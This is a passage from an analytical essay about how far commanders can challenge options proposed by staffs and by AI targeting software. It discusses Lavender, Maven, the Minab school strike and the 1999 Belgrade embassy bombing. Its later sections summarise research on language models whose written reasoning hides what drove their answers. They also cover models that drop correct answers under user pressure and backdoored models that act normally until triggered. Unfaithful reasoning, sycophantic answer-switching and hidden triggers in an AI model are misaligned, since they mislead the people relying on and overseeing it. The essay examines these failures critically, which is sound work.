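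In the Gaza account, the number of names the officer describes can't by itself explain why he spent only 20 seconds on each. "Dozens" is vague, and he may have had many other duties, but reviewing 60 names at that rate would take 20 minutes. Even the list of 37,000 allowed for much longer reviews, since 20 officers working eight hours a day could have given every name ten minutes in about 39 days. Trabucco and Larsen (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* that the volume of data can overwhelm human oversight, and at 5,000 targets a day it plausibly would. In Gaza, if the officers' account is right, someone seems to have chosen to review the names that quickly.

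### One mistake, many targets

A long target list is more dangerous when the same mistake can repeat throughout it. Suppose a hundred farms around the river town each own one trailer of the same make, and a detection model has a 5 percent chance of mislabeling each trailer as a rocket launcher. If the errors were independent, the model would mislabel about five trailers, and rarely more than ten. But if the trailers look alike, the model will tend to give them all the same label. In the extreme case, it has a 95 percent chance of getting them all right and a 5 percent chance of putting all hundred farms on the list. The expected number of mistakes is five in both cases, but in the second a commander could attack a hundred farms.

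Repetition also makes the mistake harder for an approver to catch. The fiftieth trailer looks like the 49 the approver has already accepted, and a cluster of them may look like an enemy artillery unit. The approver would learn more from one soldier's report that the supposed launcher at the crossroads is a trailer than from another hour studying the same images.

Lavender, as the officers described it, shows how such a mistake could affect people. Fortune reports that the underlying dataset included some Palestinian civil defense workers. If a model learned to treat their habits as signs of militancy, it would also give higher scores to other civil defense workers who shared them. Confirming that each was a man would remove hardly any of them from a target list. If 90 percent accuracy meant that one listed name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 names would contain 3,700 mistakes.

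Human Rights Watch (2024) raises a similar concern about four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza. It found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. A reviewer who consults the same data as the software may well confirm its mistake.

Average accuracy doesn't measure how much mistakes cluster. Tech Brew cites US military testing in which, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts about 84 percent. The figures are old, and the software has probably improved. They also don't show whether the analysts would have caught the software's mistakes.

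Staffs share mistakes as well, so a briefing with three courses of action can have less variety than it appears to. If the brigade's intelligence officer wrongly believes that the enemy's reserve is a day's march away, the ford plan, the helicopter plan and the attack on the bridge may all depend on that belief. The plans would pass the test for being distinguishable and still fail together. The planners of 1964 shared premises about Vietnam that George Ball could not get the other advisers to reconsider.

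An error in a shared model can mislead every headquarters that uses it, whereas a bad estimate in one headquarters damages only one operation. Finding the model's error requires evidence from outside the model, but engineers can then correct every copy with one update, which is much easier than retraining thousands of analysts.

### A human-made menu with minutes to decide

People wrote the options in the American nuclear war plan of the early 1960s, but the plan still put a president under the kind of pressure that critics now associate with targeting software. A planning staff near Omaha, Nebraska, drew up the first version, called the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), in the second half of 1960. The plan assigned bombers and missiles to targets in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe.

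General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed President John Kennedy on the plan in September 1961. The political scientist Scott Sagan published the text of the briefing in 1987. The plan had 14 options, but they differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare, and therefore in how many weapons they could launch. A staff college instructor might have counted them as one course of action with different start times. Lemnitzer told Kennedy that the planners had designed the plan to be carried out as a whole and that leaving out categories of target would make it less effective.

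Kennedy would also have had little time. Amoroso and colleagues put the usual flight time of a nuclear missile at less than 30 minutes. If officers needed five minutes to confirm an attack, five to reach the president and his advisers, and ten to send out the orders, the president would have at most ten minutes to decide. In 1961 most of the Soviet threat still came from bombers, which take hours to arrive, so such a short decision time became the normal assumption only as missiles replaced bombers.

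A president in that position could have understood roughly what the plan would do and refused to carry it out. But he could hardly have revised it or questioned the planners about a particular city. The attack would barely have been his own work, even though people had chosen every target. Fixed options and a short deadline can leave someone with little real choice, whether or not a machine is involved.

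Because the plan changed little from month to month, Kennedy could study it in peacetime and order changes. His administration had the planners write a more flexible version, which took effect in 1962 and separated attacks on nuclear forces from attacks on cities. In a crisis he would still have had only minutes to decide, but he would have been choosing from options he had helped to shape. A field commander similarly shapes the options by giving the staff guidance before it starts to draft.

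A commander can't study a target list this way if the software adds new entries every few minutes. The commander can set general rules in advance, such as which kinds of equipment to attack first and how much civilian risk to accept, but can't consider a particular launcher until a sensor finds it. Short deadlines are a problem whether a staff or a machine produces the options, but preparation helps much less when the list keeps changing, which gives critics a reason to worry about the machine in particular.

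Amoroso and colleagues call the president's shortage of time "inherent", because it comes from the missile's flight time. They doubt that the proposal to have AI detect launches sooner from sensor data would help, because someone would then have to check the AI. If the software raises the alarm four minutes sooner but its answer takes six minutes to check, the president has two minutes less than before.

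They give several reasons to expect *c* to be large. Even if a system is accurate on average, a given alarm may be one of the rare false ones, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war. AI systems also make perceptual mistakes that people would easily avoid. Their workings are often opaque, so an officer may need a long time to find out why an alarm went off. These reasons show that checking takes time, but not that it always takes more time than the system saves. That depends on the system and on what other evidence is available. If a separate radar confirms the launch within seconds, *c* could be very small.

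### When approvals outrun corrections

The more targets a headquarters approves each day, the more harm a shared mistake can do before anyone notices it. Suppose a mistake makes two approvals in every hundred wrong and goes unnoticed for three days. A headquarters that approves 50 targets a day would make three wrong approvals in that time. One that approves 1,000 a day would make 60, even though its software is equally accurate and people notice the mistake equally soon.

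Approving targets faster doesn't help an army discover its mistakes faster. Somebody still has to visit the site, compare photographs or listen to a survivor, and the outdated record behind the strike on the Iranian school had gone uncorrected for years. Software might help by comparing images from before and after each strike, but an army would have to invest in finding mistakes as seriously as in finding targets. Otherwise, the faster it approves targets, the more wrong ones it approves before it can correct its mistakes.

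Speed can also save lives. A rocket launcher may fire and drive off within minutes, and the brigade's soldiers may die if the approver takes an hour. The shortage of time is inherent for such a target, but not for a bridge or a warehouse, which will still be there tomorrow. A headquarters that puts both kinds of target through the same rushed review is rushing decisions that it has time to consider.

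Amoroso and colleagues call time pressure "induced" when commanders create it, and their example is Gaza. They cite an anonymous source who compared the work to a factory and said that officers believed their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Reviewers judged that way would look slow if they were careful, which would explain the 20-second reviews better than the length of the list does. But the evidence is anonymous testimony, which is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the practice breached the legal duty to take precautions in attack.

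### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of the software reply that it can give commanders more time to think. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and about 3 percent analyzing it. If he is roughly right, the old process left little time for judgment either, and software that collects the data could leave much more.

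Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and Tulskie served on the staff of a 101st Airborne Division brigade that used AI during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. They report in a Modern War Institute article that this saved time and that the staff produced three complete brigade orders in roughly 23 hours each. Under the rule that a headquarters keeps a third of the planning time, that would leave the battalions 46 hours.

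Much of the time saved came from clerical work. A tool extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's order, and the brigade sent its battalions a first warning order within an hour. Later, the lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for about 20 minutes while other officers added details. Thirty minutes after that, the staff had a first draft of the order in the Army's format. The brigade's executive officer also had an AI tool write awkward questions about the plan and put them to the staff. One was what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

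The brigade's lead planner built the courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer, rather than asking AI for them. The captains regard this as the most important finding of the exercise. They say the hours the software saved went to understanding the problem, picturing the fight and deciding which risks to accept.

The staff still had to check the output. The tools gave units the wrong names, reversed phase lines, added control measures that were not in the original order, and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these mistakes, and the captains credit their training and discipline. The officers had also just talked through the plan themselves, which must have helped, because they could compare the draft with what they remembered. In the terms of the nuclear example, *c* was small. An analyst checking a machine's detection in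 an orchard has no such memory to compare it with.

The three captains describe their own unit in a training exercise with reliable network connections, and they had no similar brigade planning without AI to compare it with. Their claim that most brigades take longer is plausible but rests on their experience. Still, the case shows that software can fit into a staff's work without taking over the framing, and that an army can use it to strengthen the commander's part in the decision.

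The same saving could have a very different effect on a targeting cell. Suppose each target takes 100 minutes of staff time, with 97 spent collecting data and three on judgment, the split Cukor describes. Ten people working twelve-hour shifts have 7,200 minutes a day, enough for 72 targets. If software cuts the collecting to seven minutes, the time available to judge each target depends on how many targets the cell takes on.

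| Targets a day | Total time for each | Left for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 100 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 144 | 50 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 720 | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 7 minutes 12 seconds | 12 seconds |

If the cell keeps to 72 targets, it has 31 times as long to think about each one as before. Even if it doubled its output, it would still have far more time per target than it used to. At 720 targets, it has no more time to judge each one than before, and at 1,000 it has less. The people and software are the same in every case.

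The brigade used the time it saved for judgment partly because it needed only one order for each mission. In targeting, another candidate is usually waiting, so saved time tends to go into approving more targets unless a commander prevents it. Admiral Cooper of Central Command has praised AI tools for turning work that took hours or days "into seconds". Officers will probably use that time to find more targets if their superiors judge them by the number they find.

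A commander may need more targets, for instance when rockets are landing on the brigade. But a higher count can hide a lack of progress. Manson told Hendrix in April 2026 that the United States had hit more than 12,000 targets in Iran and had not yet achieved its stated aims. She recalled former defense secretary Jim Mattis's remark that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy. It might have been more useful to spend time asking what the next thousand strikes were meant to accomplish than to carry them out.

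Amoroso and colleagues recommend designing systems that slow people down where a mistake would matter most. A commander could also limit how many targets each approver handles in a shift and set a minimum review time for targets that aren't about to move. A minimum time doesn't guarantee that anyone is thinking, and an enemy may exploit the delay. But these limits let the commander decide how much time for thought each attack gets, instead of letting the number of targets determine it.

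## Whether the options can be challenged

Extra time for each target helps only if somebody can use it to object. Contestability is the degree to which someone with standing, evidence and time can challenge an option and change the outcome. It has five conditions:

- The objector has standing, meaning that the organization accepts that this person may or must object.
- The objector can see the evidence behind the option.
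- There is time to examine the evidence and respond.
- The objector can propose an alternative, such as another plan, another explanation of what a building is, or a delay.
- The objection can change the outcome, because it reaches someone able and willing to act on it.

Commanders can refuse an option themselves, so the question here is whether anyone else can challenge it.

An objection usually needs all five conditions. If each held nine times out of ten, independently, all five would hold only about six times in ten (0.9⁵). In practice they tend to fail together, because staff in a rushed headquarters have less time to examine evidence and less patience with anyone who wants to examine it.

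### How officers object to a staff's plan

Armies give officers several ways to object. In the wargame, the officer who plays the enemy can expose a weakness that the other planners then have to fix. He knows the plan well and can influence it before the commander chooses. But he belongs to the same staff, may be junior to the officer whose plan he is attacking, and has to work with the other planners afterwards. The tired players Pitts saw answering "no change" in the middle of the night were entitled to object but had stopped doing so.

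A military lawyer has a more independent position and can tell the commander that an attack would be unlawful, but the lawyer's advice depends on the facts in the target file. If the file describes a school as a barracks, even a careful lawyer may find nothing wrong.

Some commanders also use a red team, a group assigned to attack the staff's assumptions. Its members have less invested in the plan, but the commander decides when to use them and whether to listen. Formal non-concurrence leaves a fuller record. In an Army staff study, a paper that recommends a decision, the affected staff sections state whether they agree, and the author attaches their objections and responds to them. The decision-maker can then see who disagreed and why. This works better for a paper that circulates for a week than for a plan due in eight hours.

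Subordinate units can object when their leaders explain back to the commander how they will carry out the order. They may know, for example, that the river is too deep at the ford. By then the commander has chosen a course of action, and changing the plan would leave every unit less time to prepare.

Loyalty can stop an objection even when nobody forbids it. Officers who have spent all night on a plan tend to defend it, and anyone who objects late is asking colleagues to start again. In 1964, George Ball's colleagues held back his dissent on Vietnam without being ordered to.

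A dispute from the war with Iran, over where to put a headquarters rather than what to attack, shows how hard it can be to object from below. On March 1, 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in the port of Shuaiba, Kuwait. Soldiers said that before the war they had seen intelligence that put the site on an Iranian target list, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, and a major who survived has complained to Congress that senior officers ignored warnings. The Army's investigation concluded that "every effort" was made to prevent the deaths. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that this conflicts with some of the sworn statements in the Army's report. If the soldiers are right, they had evidence and some time,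 and they told people who could have acted, but they had no way to make those people act.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, which was the only target the CIA picked in the 11-week campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to a House committee that July, in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

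The CIA had the correct street address for the target agency's headquarters but needed coordinates for the bombs. None of the three maps its staff consulted showed the building, so an intelligence officer estimated its position with land-navigation techniques that soldiers use to locate distant points. Tenet said these techniques give only an approximate location and that nobody should use them for bombing. The headquarters was about 300 meters from the estimated position.

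Many people then had a chance to catch the error. The CIA held three meetings on the nomination, but nobody explained or questioned how the officer had found the building. The file contained no warning about the location, so reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database entry, and the two matched because both came from the same mistaken work. Reviewers also checked for protected buildings nearby, but every database still had the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. Some American officials had visited the new embassy, but no one consulted them.

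One intelligence officer did object. He heard of the nomination by chance and remembered seeing, some years before, that the headquarters was a block from the chosen building. On May 4 he called an officer at the task force in Naples responsible for the target, and that evening he found information that supported his memory. He left for two days of training without passing it on, unaware that the building was on the target list. When he returned on May 7 and learned that the attack was planned for that night, he called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way.

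This officer had evidence and could point to another building as the alternative. His standing was weak because the target was outside his normal responsibilities. He also had three days, which might have been enough if he had known there was a deadline. But he spoke only to working-level officers, and his doubts never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike. The officers in Europe thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the same agency. Tenet said recollections differed about exactly what each side said and heard.

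Having a human staff did not make the Belgrade nomination easy to challenge. Several layers of reviewers added little protection because they all relied on one location that nobody had examined. But a person with no duty to check the target remembered an old detail, saw that it mattered and started making calls. Targeting software will not flag that kind of problem unless somebody has connected it to the right information and designed it to look for conflicts.

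Tenet promised faster updates to critical databases and said that government agencies would report whenever an embassy moved or opened. In future conflicts, the United States would also ask other governments where their facilities were. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, told the same hearing that the Pentagon would change its targeting procedures (Hamre 1999, *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*). Most of Tenet's specific reforms concerned embassies, but the same weakness could affect any building whose use had changed.

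### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead differ. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. In March, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry blamed the outdated Defense Intelligence Agency record, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays the *New York Times*. Officials involved in the full investigation gave Bloomberg a similar but more detailed account. They said the records still listed the site as a facility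 of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Personnel entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day.

Evidence that the site had changed was available. Besides the barrier between the school and the base, commercial satellite images show a soccer pitch and playground markings in 2018. The officials said some American analysts noticed the changes. One logged remarks about them as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting.

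That analyst had at least six years, compared with three days for the officer in 1999, and was presumably doing an ordinary part of the job. The remarks could not change the outcome because the people reviewing the target apparently never saw them. Those reviewers had the authority to object but lacked the evidence. Both strikes followed from a wrong record that somebody inside the government could have corrected.

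The military had also removed some of the people most likely to ask about civilians. According to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, the Trump administration in 2025 ended a civilian-protection program that the Pentagon had launched in 2022 and that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Bloomberg reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team went from ten people to one, and that no one from such a team reviewed the Minab site. The review had become routine but was not mandatory. Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the year. That is plausible for the total, but Bloomberg found it unclear whether a review would have raised questions about this school.

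AI's alleged role has not been established. The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this. They also said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. No public account claims that a detection model mistook the school for a military building.

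If the officials are right, the software may have worked as specified and still made a challenge less likely, because people assumed it was doing a check that it wasn't. The reviewers in 1999 made the same kind of assumption about the CIA. A person familiar with Maven told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it has already caught some. This could be an improvement if the feature compares a record with independent information, but if it only compares the record with copies of itself, it will repeat the circular check from Belgrade.

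A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The mission said the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, did not adequately verify it, and acted recklessly. The officials instead emphasized an old record, though both accounts could be true. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts also concluded the school was the intended point of impact. The White House attacked the Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

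The American investigation has some independence because a general from outside Central Command is leading it (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). But outsiders cannot examine its evidence. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, while advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Draft bills in both houses of Congress would compel its release. The Pentagon still had not stated the causes in late November, according to an *Atlantic* article summarized in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

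### Challenging what software proposes

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An approver can always click "reject", so they have standing to challenge an option and usually the power to change the outcome, but it is harder to have the evidence needed for a challenge.

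How hard a target is to challenge depends on where it came from. When a model detects a launcher in an orchard, the analyst can look at the same picture and disagree. A target from a database is harder to challenge, because the entry may look equally solid whether someone confirmed it last week or in 2013. Software could show the date and source of the latest independent confirmation beside every target. A lawyer or junior analyst who saw that nobody had confirmed a building's use for ten years would have a reason to object, even without knowing that the building was a school.

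An objector also needs to know whom to tell. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, but that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. An analyst who suspects a problem might therefore have to find out whether it lies in the agency's record, the company's software or another company's model. Companies often keep their models' training data and internal workings secret, so the analyst may be unable to tell, whereas a staff officer who doubts a colleague's fuel estimate can ask to see the figures.

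Independent testing can partly make up for this secrecy, since testers can find out how a system behaves without knowing how it works. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list faults that such testing should look for. An enemy might corrupt the training data, or a language model might understate likely civilian harm because it has learned to produce the answers officers want. But testing may miss some tampering. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that a tampered model can behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and that this hidden behavior can survive standard safety measures.

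If the software correctly displayed a false record, testing the model alone would probably not have exposed the problem at Minab. Testers would have to examine the people, the data and the software together. They could plant twenty outdated records in an exercise and count how many the headquarters catches. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the pictures that baggage screeners see.

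Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers fully autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, it does not extend to decision-support systems that analyze intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action, so it does not require this kind of scrutiny for them. The directive applies to a drone that selects and attacks a target without further human action, but not to software that recommends the same target to an officer who then orders a missile strike.

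The directive gives senior officials a formal chance to object to certain autonomous weapons before the military fields them, but nobody gets the same chance with targeting software. The law of armed conflict still governs the attack, and the Pentagon can test the software under other rules. Both narrow the gap, but it still matters for whether the options can be challenged. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to cover targeting software. They would also have the Pentagon buy only systems whose makers declare the limits on how far the systems can be interpreted. An extended directive would do more good if it covered the data and how units use the software, as well as the model.

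### What an audit can find

Software has one large advantage over a staff. It can log every recommendation, the data behind it, who accepted it and how long they took to do so. An auditor can search thousands of these entries at once, which nobody can do with conversations in a headquarters. Investigators of the Belgrade bombing could not settle what two officers had said on the telephone, and historians needed surviving drafts to work out how the Vietnam options had changed.

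Suppose a headquarters has logged 5,000 recommendations and 2 percent of them rest on outdated records. An auditor who thoroughly checks 150 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of these, because the chance of missing them all is roughly 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 5 percent. At an hour per recommendation, the work would take 13 people one twelve-hour shift. After finding a bad record, the auditor could search the log for every other target with the same features, such as an old record for a site with new walls.

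An audit could also examine the candidates the software excluded, if the system keeps them. In the earlier invented example, a strict threshold excluded 9,831 candidates, of which 80 were real targets. A random sample of 500 excluded candidates would contain about four real targets. Analysts who recognized those four could estimate how many the model was missing, which the ordinary display never shows. Staff officers seldom keep a comparable file of the plans they dropped.

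A log of when each reviewer opened and approved a name would help with disputes like the one over Lavender, because it would show how long the reviews took.

Logs are useful only to people who can see them and check them against another source. An auditor with the same outdated database as the targeting staff would have approved the Minab site as a target. A log also won't show why someone clicked "accept". A language model's written explanation may not reflect what produced its answer, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for reasoning records that are faithful as well as readable. The military usually controls the logs, so the public can't tell whether the Minab inquiry has good records of what happened inside Maven.

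An audit also normally comes after the attack. It can correct the model or the database before the next thousand targets are selected, and over a long war that may save more lives than any single objection. But it cannot help the people already attacked because of the error. Audits therefore support the claim that software can be easier to correct than a staff, but they do not make an individual target easier to challenge before the attack.

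### Making it easier to object

Talbert wants software to make rejecting a target as easy as accepting it. He argues that people will approve by default if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one. He also wants reviewers to have quick access to the underlying evidence.

This is sensible and easy to do, but clicks are a small part of the effort. Somebody who suspects that a building is no longer a barracks may need an hour to find recent images and call another agency, while accepting the target takes seconds. A better button would put the target on hold and pass the question to someone with time to answer it. If reviewers held 100 of 1,000 targets a day and each question took an hour, the headquarters would need nine more analysts on twelve-hour shifts. Holds would suit buildings better than launchers, which can move.

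Talbert's proposal to have one person find a target and another authorize the attack would not have been enough in Belgrade. The CIA found the building and others reviewed it, and the separation encouraged each group to assume that the other had checked it. Talbert is right to want an independent judgment from the second person, but for the judgment to be independent, that person also needs different evidence.

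Hiding the machine's confidence score until the analyst has made a judgment would help with the launcher in the orchard. For a building, hiding the existing label might be more useful. An analyst who looked at the Minab site without first reading that it belonged to the Revolutionary Guard might have noticed the soccer pitch and asked what the place was. Nobody can be sure of that, but the effect of hiding labels would be easy to test on old images.

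His one-sentence rationale needs a similar change. Before the Minab strike, an officer could have written a clear and sincere sentence saying that the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility and that destroying it would weaken Iran's navy, and still have been wrong. That would have been harder if the sentence also had to state who last confirmed the building's use, when, and from what source. Tenet drew much the same lesson from Belgrade, that a nomination should state how confident the analysts are in a location and how they determined it.

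Talbert admits that his safeguards take people and time, that some are impractical when a missile is seconds away, and that officers under pressure will find ways around them. A sentence that officers are required to write can turn into a stock phrase that everyone pastes in. He also thinks that no interface will help much if officers suffer for hesitating. A headquarters that counts the targets each analyst approves could also count the objections that turned out to be right, and promote the people who raised them.

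## Whether the commander can question the framers

A commander who doubts an option can start by asking the officer who drafted it, without an audit or a red team. Four questions cover most of what the commander needs to know: why this option, what did you leave out, what would change your view, and how sure are you? Software can now give some kind of answer to all four, so the comparison with a human staff depends on how good those answers are.

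A detection model, like the one that found the launcher in the orchard, outputs only a label and a score unless engineers add something to explain them. A language model will produce a fluent English answer to any question, and that fluency makes its answers easier to use but harder to judge.

### Why this option

A good answer gives the commander a reason that somebody can check and the commander can adopt. Suppose the operations officer prefers the ford because enemy air defenses cover the helicopter route. The commander can ask the intelligence officer whether that is true, and can later give the same reason for the decision.

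Staff officers don't always give their real reasons. The operations officer may have chosen the ford because a crossing went well for him last year, and noticed the air defenses only afterwards. He may be repeating what he thinks the commander believes, or defending a plan that a captain wrote before going off shift. A commander who has worked with him for a year can often tell.

For a detection model, engineers can add a feature-based explanation, which marks the parts of the image that most affected the score. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College study of AI in command systems, repeats a well-known story about a classifier that reliably distinguished huskies from wolves. Researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background. If the explanation marks wheel ruts in the orchard image and not the vehicle, the analyst has good reason to distrust the score.

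A language model can give written reasons and link to the reports it used. A link lets the commander check whether a report exists and supports the claim, but not whether the report led to the recommendation. In Minab, a link would presumably have pointed to the same outdated record. Some stated reasons may also be guesses. Pfaff writes that Scale Donovan, a planning platform built on language models, cannot do calculations or work with terrain, so it guesses when someone asks about movement rates. A commander who reads that the brigade needs two hours to reach the ford should ask how the software got that figure.

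Researchers can plant a hint in a question to test whether a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, with and without hints such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. The reasoning did so in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of these cases, depending on the model. For hints about the user's opinion, the overall rate was 53.9 percent.

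These models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and many products hide this reasoning. In a keyword count, the hint was mentioned in the reasoning about 87.5 percent of the time and in the answer only about 28.6 percent of the time, so a commander who saw only the answer would miss most of the admissions. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

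In a headquarters, the hint might be a line in the prompt saying that the division commander thinks a building is a barracks. The software could agree and cite the fence and the parked trucks without mentioning the commander. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this fault a shortcut. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning. With a shortcut, the prompt also affects the answer directly, so the reasoning can look complete and still omit what determined the answer.

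*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but that a model can also keep producing reasoning long after settling on an answer. A worked comparison of fuel for three routes therefore probably deserves more trust than an explanation of why a familiar-looking building is a barracks. None of these studies gave the same test to staff officers, who might also do badly.

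### What was left out

An officer who answers this question well tells the commander that the team considered a helicopter plan and dropped it because of the weather. The commander can then ask whether the forecast has changed. But the officer may have forgotten the plan or want to protect the one he prefers. Or nobody may have thought of using helicopters, in which case even an honest officer can't tell the commander about the option.

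Software can answer questions about anything it has scored and kept better than a staff can. The commander could ask for every possible launcher that scored below the threshold within five kilometers of the ford, and get the list in seconds. The software could also show which areas nobody has photographed since yesterday.

A commander can ask a language model that drafts plans for more options, such as five that don't use the ford. But the new plans don't show which options were rejected earlier. Unless the system has logged its earlier drafts, a model asked what it left out will make up a plausible list. The operations officer, by contrast, may remember options the staff argued about and rejected, such as using helicopters.

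Omission can also be a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes responses that leave out relevant caveats or alternatives because raising them would be uncomfortable. A commander who praises the ford plan in the prompt may therefore hear less about its flaws.

### What would change your view

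If the operations officer says he would drop the ford plan if the water rose above a meter, the commander knows what to watch and can send a scout to measure the depth. An officer who can't name anything that would change his mind is probably too attached to the plan. But an officer may name something he is sure won't happen, or honestly misjudge how he would react.

The staff can give the software the same problem in a fresh session, changing only the river's depth, and see whether it still recommends the ford. The commander can't test the operations officer this way, because the officer can't forget his first plan. If each software run took two minutes, the staff could vary ten facts one at a time in 20 minutes.

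Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran a test of this kind on ten language models. Each model classified a text, edited the text just enough to change its own classification, and then classified the edited version. The researchers measured faithfulness as the share of edits that worked:

*F* = (1/*N*) × Σ **1**[*f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)]

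Here *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to the original text, *f*(*x*′) is its answer to the edited one, and *N* is the number of texts. The term in brackets is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they don't. Suppose planning software lists a decisive fact for each of 20 recommendations, and changing those facts reverses 14 of them. Then *F* is 14/20, or 0.7. The changes also have to be small, because raising the river to five meters would rule out any ford and wouldn't help find the software's actual limit.

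Larger models did better, gaining about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. When models had to identify their key reasons before making the edit, their edits matched human ideas of relevant evidence more closely but were less faithful to the models' own behavior. A headquarters that requires software to list its "key reasons" might similarly get explanations that are more convincing but less true. The percentages may not apply to military planning, because the models were several generations old and the texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences, but staffs could use the same method.

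The session has to be fresh because seeing its earlier answer may bias the model, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out. *Position* (2026) describes a similar check, which changes the factors that a model identified as decisive in its reasoning, and suggests that developers could also use it to train models to give more faithful reasons.

### How sure are you

In a good answer, the officer separates what he knows from what he assumes and says how often such judgments turn out to be right. Officers often answer badly. "Fairly sure" may mean 60 percent to the speaker and 90 percent to the listener. A captain may sound surer than he is because hesitation looks weak, or less sure so that nobody can blame him later.

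None of these motives affects a detection score. If a headquarters has tested the model in similar conditions, it can work out how often patches with that score turn out to be launchers. Few staff officers could say as precisely how often their own judgments turn out to be right.

Questioning a language model can change its answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside models when a user asks "Are you sure?" without adding any information. They found components that suppress the original correct answer and promote a revised one. A commander may often ask a staff officer the same question, and an officer who knows the ground can say yes and explain why, but a language model may abandon a correct assessment just because someone asked.

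Stating a view can have a large effect too. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five models on clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs. They repeated questions that each model had answered correctly, adding a message that supported a wrong answer. The rate at which models switched to that answer, averaged over five kinds of message, ranged from 17 to 60 percent. The most effective message was a flat statement of the wrong answer, which worked 58 percent of the time on average. A claim of authority worked 45 percent of the time, and an expression of strong conviction only 24 percent.

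None of the images was military, and the models were not the strongest available. But the results suggest that a commander could distort an assessment without invoking rank, just by remarking that the object is a launcher. *SWAY* (2026) reports that models were much less sycophantic when users asked a question than when they made a statement, and more sycophantic when users wrote in the first person, so "What is this vehicle?" is a safer prompt than "I think this is a launcher."

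### Justification on demand

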